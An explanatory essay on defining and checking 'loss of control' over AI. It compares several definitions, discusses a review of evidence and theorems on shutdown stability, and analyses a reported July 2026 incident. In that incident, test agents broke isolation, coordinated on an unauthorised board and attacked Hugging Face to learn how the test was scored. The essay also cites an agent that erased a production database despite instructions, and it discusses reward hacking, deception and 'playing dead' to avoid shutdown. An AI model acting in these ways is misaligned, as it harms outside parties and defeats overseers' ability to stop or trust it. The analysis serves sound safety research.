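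Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In the building, the agent might accidentally lose the keys to two of the person's rooms. The person's POWER would then fall from 0.75 to 0.50, while the agent's would stay at 0.67. A faulty system that disrupted the food supply would have the same effect on a larger scale.

Humans can also lose control gradually. Chin and colleagues describe work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on how economies, cultures and states could stop following human preferences as AI takes on more of their work. For example, a firm that replaces its staff with AI no longer depends on their cooperation, and a state that taxes such firms depends less on its citizens' earnings. Each decision might be reasonable for the people making it, and the loss could happen without any AI system seeking power or resisting shutdown.

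## How can a claim about loss of control be checked?

If people lose control gradually, through decisions that each seem reasonable, they may be unable to tell when it happened or whether it has happened yet. Sudden incidents are also hard to judge, because researchers and official bodies use "loss of control" for events that range from an AI system cheating on a test to human extinction. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that AI companies' published safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria.

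### Four definitions

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by its chairs on a Future of Life Institute website. Loss of control is one of four risks that the Code requires developers to assess in every case, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

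*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes a longer version of the definition that lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking. These are only examples, so a model that is merely unreliable could also meet it.

The wording does not specify whether people must lose all three abilities or only one. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) suggest that losing the ability to direct a system reliably could be enough, in which case loss of control already happens. They cite a coding system that erased a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

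The International AI Safety Report, a research review written by a large group of experts, defines loss of control more strictly. Its 2025 edition required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The case of the erased database would not qualify, because people easily regained control of the system. Stix and colleagues point out that this wording does not settle whether a case counts if recovery is possible but extremely costly. The 2026 edition seems to include such cases. ASIS International summarizes its definition as at least one system operating beyond anyone's control, where regaining control can be expensive or even impossible.

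Stix and colleagues replace the single threshold with three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The degrees depend on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Stix and colleagues use economic cost to measure both. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They set the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none of these 12 scenarios is a deviation.

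Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their measure cannot separate the two. Two failures that each cost $10 billion, one in an hour and the other over ten years, would score the same on both scales. Stix and colleagues accept that cost may not be the best measure and invite others to refine it.

Chin and colleagues object that most writers discuss losing control without first defining it. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. This moves the focus away from the AI system, since complete command of it is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to get what they need.

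The table applies the four definitions to the erased database.

| Definition | What people lose | Must recovery be difficult? | Does the erased database count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably | No | Yes, if losing one ability is enough |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Anyone's control over at least one AI system | Yes | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Depends on the scenario | No, but difficulty raises the degree | As a deviation, if it cost less than $1.4 billion |
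| Chin and colleagues | The ability to set goals and reliably achieve them | No | Yes, for the company's goal of keeping its data safe |

### Four requirements for being in control

Chin and colleagues derive four requirements from their definition. The first is the ability to set goals and change them when they fail or stop being useful. A job applicant whose applications all fail can apply elsewhere or decide to retire early. Someone who can only repeat the same failing application has lost some control, even if nobody is obstructing them.

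The second requirement is a working control loop, which consists of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the target and turns the heating on or off. It then measures again, because the room and the weather keep changing. A fault in any of the three steps can break the loop. For example, a thermostat next to a sunny window may switch the heating off while the rest of the room is cold.

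The third requirement is requisite variety, the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby's term for the capacity to deal with whatever disturbances the environment produces. Even with a working loop, a heater can be too weak to control the temperature. Suppose a building loses 1 kilowatt of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. A 25-kilowatt heater can keep the building at 20°C until the outside temperature falls below −5°C. If somebody caps the heater at 15 kilowatts, it can do so only down to 5°C. Chin and colleagues call the heater's full capacity its intrinsic variety and its capacity under the cap its effective variety. Control requires the effective variety to match the disturbances.

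Speed is part of variety too. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year cannot control it, however powerful the heater.

The fourth requirement, goal alignment, applies when parts of a system have their own goals. A delivery company's drivers, for example, have their own reasons for working. Their goals need to agree with the company's only where they affect deliveries, so a driver's wish to learn the guitar after work is irrelevant. But enforcing alignment can reduce variety. If the company forbids drivers to leave their routes, it prevents private errands but also stops them from driving around a closed road.

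AI can undermine any of these requirements. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The courts may have the same goals and procedures as before, but the disturbances now exceed their capacity to handle them.

The word "reliably" makes this definition of control less strict than Garrabrant's, under which an agent must be able both to guarantee an outcome and to prevent it. But Chin and colleagues let the people who set a goal decide how reliably they must be able to achieve it. This makes it harder to show that control has been lost, because people can adjust their goals to what they can still achieve. Suppose an AI system takes over a town's decisions about how much water to take from its river. If the residents stop trying to influence the amount and choose only the colour of the water tower, they may reliably achieve every goal they set. Chin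 and colleagues would call this a partial loss of the ability to set goals, but an observer would notice it only by comparing the town's present goals with its earlier ones.

### What a checkable claim must state

The disagreements between the definitions show what a claim has to specify before anyone can test it:

1. Who had control. The Code refers to "humans" and the International AI Safety Report to "anyone", while the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) refers to a human operator. An operator can lose control of a system that the developer can still switch off. The claim must also show that the party had control to begin with, since nobody can lose what they never had.
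2. Over what. This can be a system's actions, its shutdown, or a goal such as a supply of clean water. The claim should fix the goal in advance, so that lowering it later does not hide a loss.
3. With what reliability. One failure in a million attempts removes control under a worst-case definition but may be acceptable under a statistical one.
4. For how long. A door that nobody can stop from closing at the next step may be fully controllable one step later.
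5. With what route to recovery. The claim should say who could restore control, by what means and at what cost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reserves level 5 of its scale for cases in which corrective measures do not work.
6. Whether it concerns optimal or actual policies. The theorems on power-seeking mostly describe what optimal policies would do under many reward functions. They are not observations of any particular system, and a well-behaved system does not refute them.

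Take the claim "The company has lost control of its AI agents." A checkable version, with invented details, might read:

In May, the operators on duty could stop any of the company's purchasing agents within one minute, and fewer than 1% of stop commands failed. Between 3 and 9 June, 40 of 200 stop commands failed. The operators regained control on 9 June by cancelling the agents' passwords, which took six hours. These figures describe the agents' recorded behaviour.

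Anyone with access to the records could confirm or refute each part. The new version also leaves out the claim that the agents resisted, which the old one may have implied, because a network fault could have blocked the commands. To claim resistance, the company would have to show that the commands reached the agents and that the agents avoided them.

The figure for May requires many tests. If 1% of commands fail, the chance of 299 successes in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So the company would need about 299 tests without a failure to support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For a rate below 0.1%, it would need about 2,995.

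This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Agents that run on the same model may share a fault that appears only in one kind of situation, and thousands of successful tests in other situations would provide little evidence about whether that fault exists.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

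METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August 2026. It reported that the test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 agents joined the attack. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

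The definitions give different verdicts on these facts:

| Definition | Was this loss of control? | What one would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, if losing one ability is enough | Yes, if the agents' conduct shows that OpenAI could not direct them reliably | How often similar tests stayed within their limits |
| EU Code, if people must lose all three abilities | Unclear | Whether OpenAI could have modified or stopped the agents during the attack |
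| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Probably not, if containment worked | Whether any agents escaped containment, and what regaining control cost |
| Stix and colleagues | A deviation or a bounded loss | The total damage and how hard it was to stop |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for some goals of OpenAI and Hugging Face | How reliably each had achieved those goals before |

Barrett and colleagues use the simplest test, which comes from safety engineering. Designers state the limits a system must stay within, and control has failed when the system leaves them. If isolation was one of those limits, control failed when the agents began to exchange messages, before they attacked anyone. This test helps find faults early, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless breach from a disaster.

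The most important missing fact is whether the agents would have stopped if OpenAI had tried to stop them on 11 July. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition applies here because it covers requests that nobody actually made. If OpenAI could have ended the test with one command, the main failure was in noticing what the agents were doing, which Chin and colleagues call the sensing step of the control loop. If the agents would have kept going, the incident would be a more serious loss of control, even with the same damage.

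Knowing why about 500 agents did not join the attack would also help. They might have declined, or they might never have learned of it. Refusals would suggest that agents in the same test can respond differently to the same opportunity, but if the agents never learned of the attack, their absence would be little evidence of how they would behave next time.

METR's finding about motive doesn't affect most of the verdicts, since none of the four definitions requires an agent to seek power. But it does matter for predicting what similar agents might do. Cohen argues that an advanced agent would investigate what determines its reward, and the behaviour resembles this, although a test score need not be the reward the agent was trained on. Breaking into a company to learn about a scoring system crosses a serious boundary, but it doesn't show that the agent has a lasting aim of gaining power.

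The reported facts support the claim that between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI did not keep agents under test from attacking an outside company, and that it did not identify them as the probable attackers until 20 July. This claim concerns the policies actually followed in one test. It does not establish whether anyone could have stopped the agents sooner or how likely such an event is to happen again.

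### A review of the evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) looks for broader evidence in 19 studies of AI systems released up to mid-2025, so it does not cover the July incident. It defines loss of control from the developer's point of view, as the failure to reliably predict or steer a system, and considers only systems that resist oversight and seek power.

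The review covers eight properties that might enable a system to do this. Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity: does the test measure the property itself? A model might appear to know facts about itself because it has memorised them.
- Content validity: does the test cover the whole property, or only a small part of it?
- External validity: would the result also hold outside the experiment?

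They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study with an "insufficient" rating on any of the three counts as speculative. A study with mostly cautious ratings makes the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on its result, and one with mostly good ratings makes it highly plausible or implausible. The reviewers then combined the studies of each property:

| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
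|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, but the models may only have been responding to artificial prompts |
| Reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
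| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The study with the best method found evidence against it |

Their overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This term describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, so it does not mean "unlikely". No study was strong enough to support a "highly plausible" verdict on any property, and none had high external validity.

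The verdict on situational awareness depends heavily on how strictly one scores the studies. Stricter scoring changes it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". It therefore helps to check the underlying ratings before using the verdict.

Uuk and colleagues note that they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results. Even so, the evidence was strong enough only for the weaker positive verdict. But they also argue that there may be no responsible way to collect strong evidence about the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of whether a system can copy itself and escape could cause harm.

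The eight properties are harder to combine than the overall verdict suggests. According to the review, threat models identify all eight as necessary for loss of control. If they are all necessary, loss of control can be no more plausible than the least plausible property, and the verdict on situational awareness would make loss of control less plausible overall. If they are only contributing factors, a system might become uncontrollable without some of them. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how the properties interact, so the overall verdict is best read as a summary of eight separate bodies of evidence.

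The July incident is relevant to external validity because the agents harmed a real company. But it was not a controlled study, and it cannot show how often such behaviour occurs or which property caused it.

### When good behaviour carries over to a new setting

If a test has low external validity, an agent might accept shutdown in the test but avoid it in use. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* contains two theorems about when an agent that shuts down in one MDP will also shut down in a similar one. Both theorems use a set of "safe" states that an agent cannot leave, such as Off in the eight-state example.

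The first theorem concerns policies that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose that in the tested model, every policy whose value is within ε of the best reaches a safe state within N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar model, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches one within N + 1 steps on average, provided that no other state resembles a safe state too closely. With N = 20 and ε = 0.5, every policy within 0.25 of the best would shut down within 21 steps on average.

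The theorem measures similarity by rewards and consequences. The distance between two states is the largest value, over all actions, of

c_R × (difference in reward) + c_T × (distance between the distributions of next states).

The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. The definition is recursive, because the distance between two states depends on the distances between the states that follow them. Two models are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

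An example shows why the resemblance condition is necessary. In the tested model, the agent does a job with a reward of 10 and then enters Off, where it receives 0 forever. In the new model, the job leads instead to a state called Sleep. From Sleep, the agent can choose an action that gives no reward and has a 0.1% chance per step of returning it to the job. With γ and c_T both at 0.9, the distance between Off and the job is about 1, but between Off and Sleep it is only about 0.009.

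The two models are therefore very similar, yet the agent now never shuts down. It sleeps for 1,000 steps on average and then goes back to work, because the job still gives a reward of 10. For two models 0.009 apart, the theorem applies only if every other state is more than about 0.095 from Off, and Sleep is about a tenth of that distance away.

The paper calls this "playing dead" and compares it to deception. In both the paper's general construction and this example, every route to Off leads to the new state instead, so the agent can't shut down even if it prefers to. The example is therefore better evidence that testers could mistake a standby state for shutdown than that an agent would choose to deceive them. If both Off and Sleep were available at the end of the job, choosing Sleep would gain the agent only about 0.08, so a nearly optimal policy might choose either.

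The second theorem is about one fixed policy, which need not be optimal, and so is closer to a claim about an actual system. For a language model, each state includes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text the model has received. Similar texts usually have similar embeddings. The theorem limits how much the probability of eventually shutting down can fall when the model of the environment changes slightly. It measures the size of a change as

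½ × number of states × b × total movement of the embeddings + total change in the transition probabilities,

where b is a limit on how sharply the policy's choices can change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by less than B times this size, with

B = 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × number of safe states.

The longer the agent tends to run before it shuts down, the closer λ (lambda) is to 1. If an agent has one ordinary state and one safe state, and a 10% chance of shutting down at each step, then λ = 0.9 and B = 10 × 11 = 110. A change of size 0.0001 then lowers the probability of shutdown by less than 1.1 percentage points. If the chance per step is 1%, B = 100 × 101 = 10,100. The limit for the same change is then 101 percentage points, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 100.

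A large number of states weakens the limit further. With a million states and b = 1, moving the embeddings by a total of one millionth counts as a change of size 0.5. Even with B at 110, the limit is then far above 100%. The paper acknowledges that its bounds may be too weak for practical use and suggests experiments to test whether good behaviour persists under larger changes than the theorems cover.

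A more capable model may also be better at telling a test from real use. Its embeddings of the two would then be further apart, which would weaken the guarantee. Developers can at least measure this distance to check whether it is growing.

Even if a change is small enough, the theorems establish only that an agent shuts down eventually. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step of any MDP guarantees that the agent stops after at most a million steps on average. Before then, the agent could do a great deal of harm or resist shutdown for a long time. Neither theorem involves a person's request to stop, so neither establishes obedience or vigilance.

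The first theorem also requires a known reward function, so it doesn't cover an agent that has learned a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The second theorem avoids this problem because it depends only on behaviour, but developers first have to establish that the policy is safe in the tested model. The paper suggests doing this by running the policy from a random sample of starting states, which again requires many tests to support a claim of a low failure rate.

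Both theorems also depend on an accurate model of the setting. In the July incident, the agents were supposed to be isolated but could communicate. If a message between two agents has no chance of arriving in the model but always arrives in reality, one transition probability rises from 0 to 1 and another falls from 1 to 0, a total change of 2. With B at 110, the limit on how far the probability of shutdown could fall would then be 22,000 percentage points.
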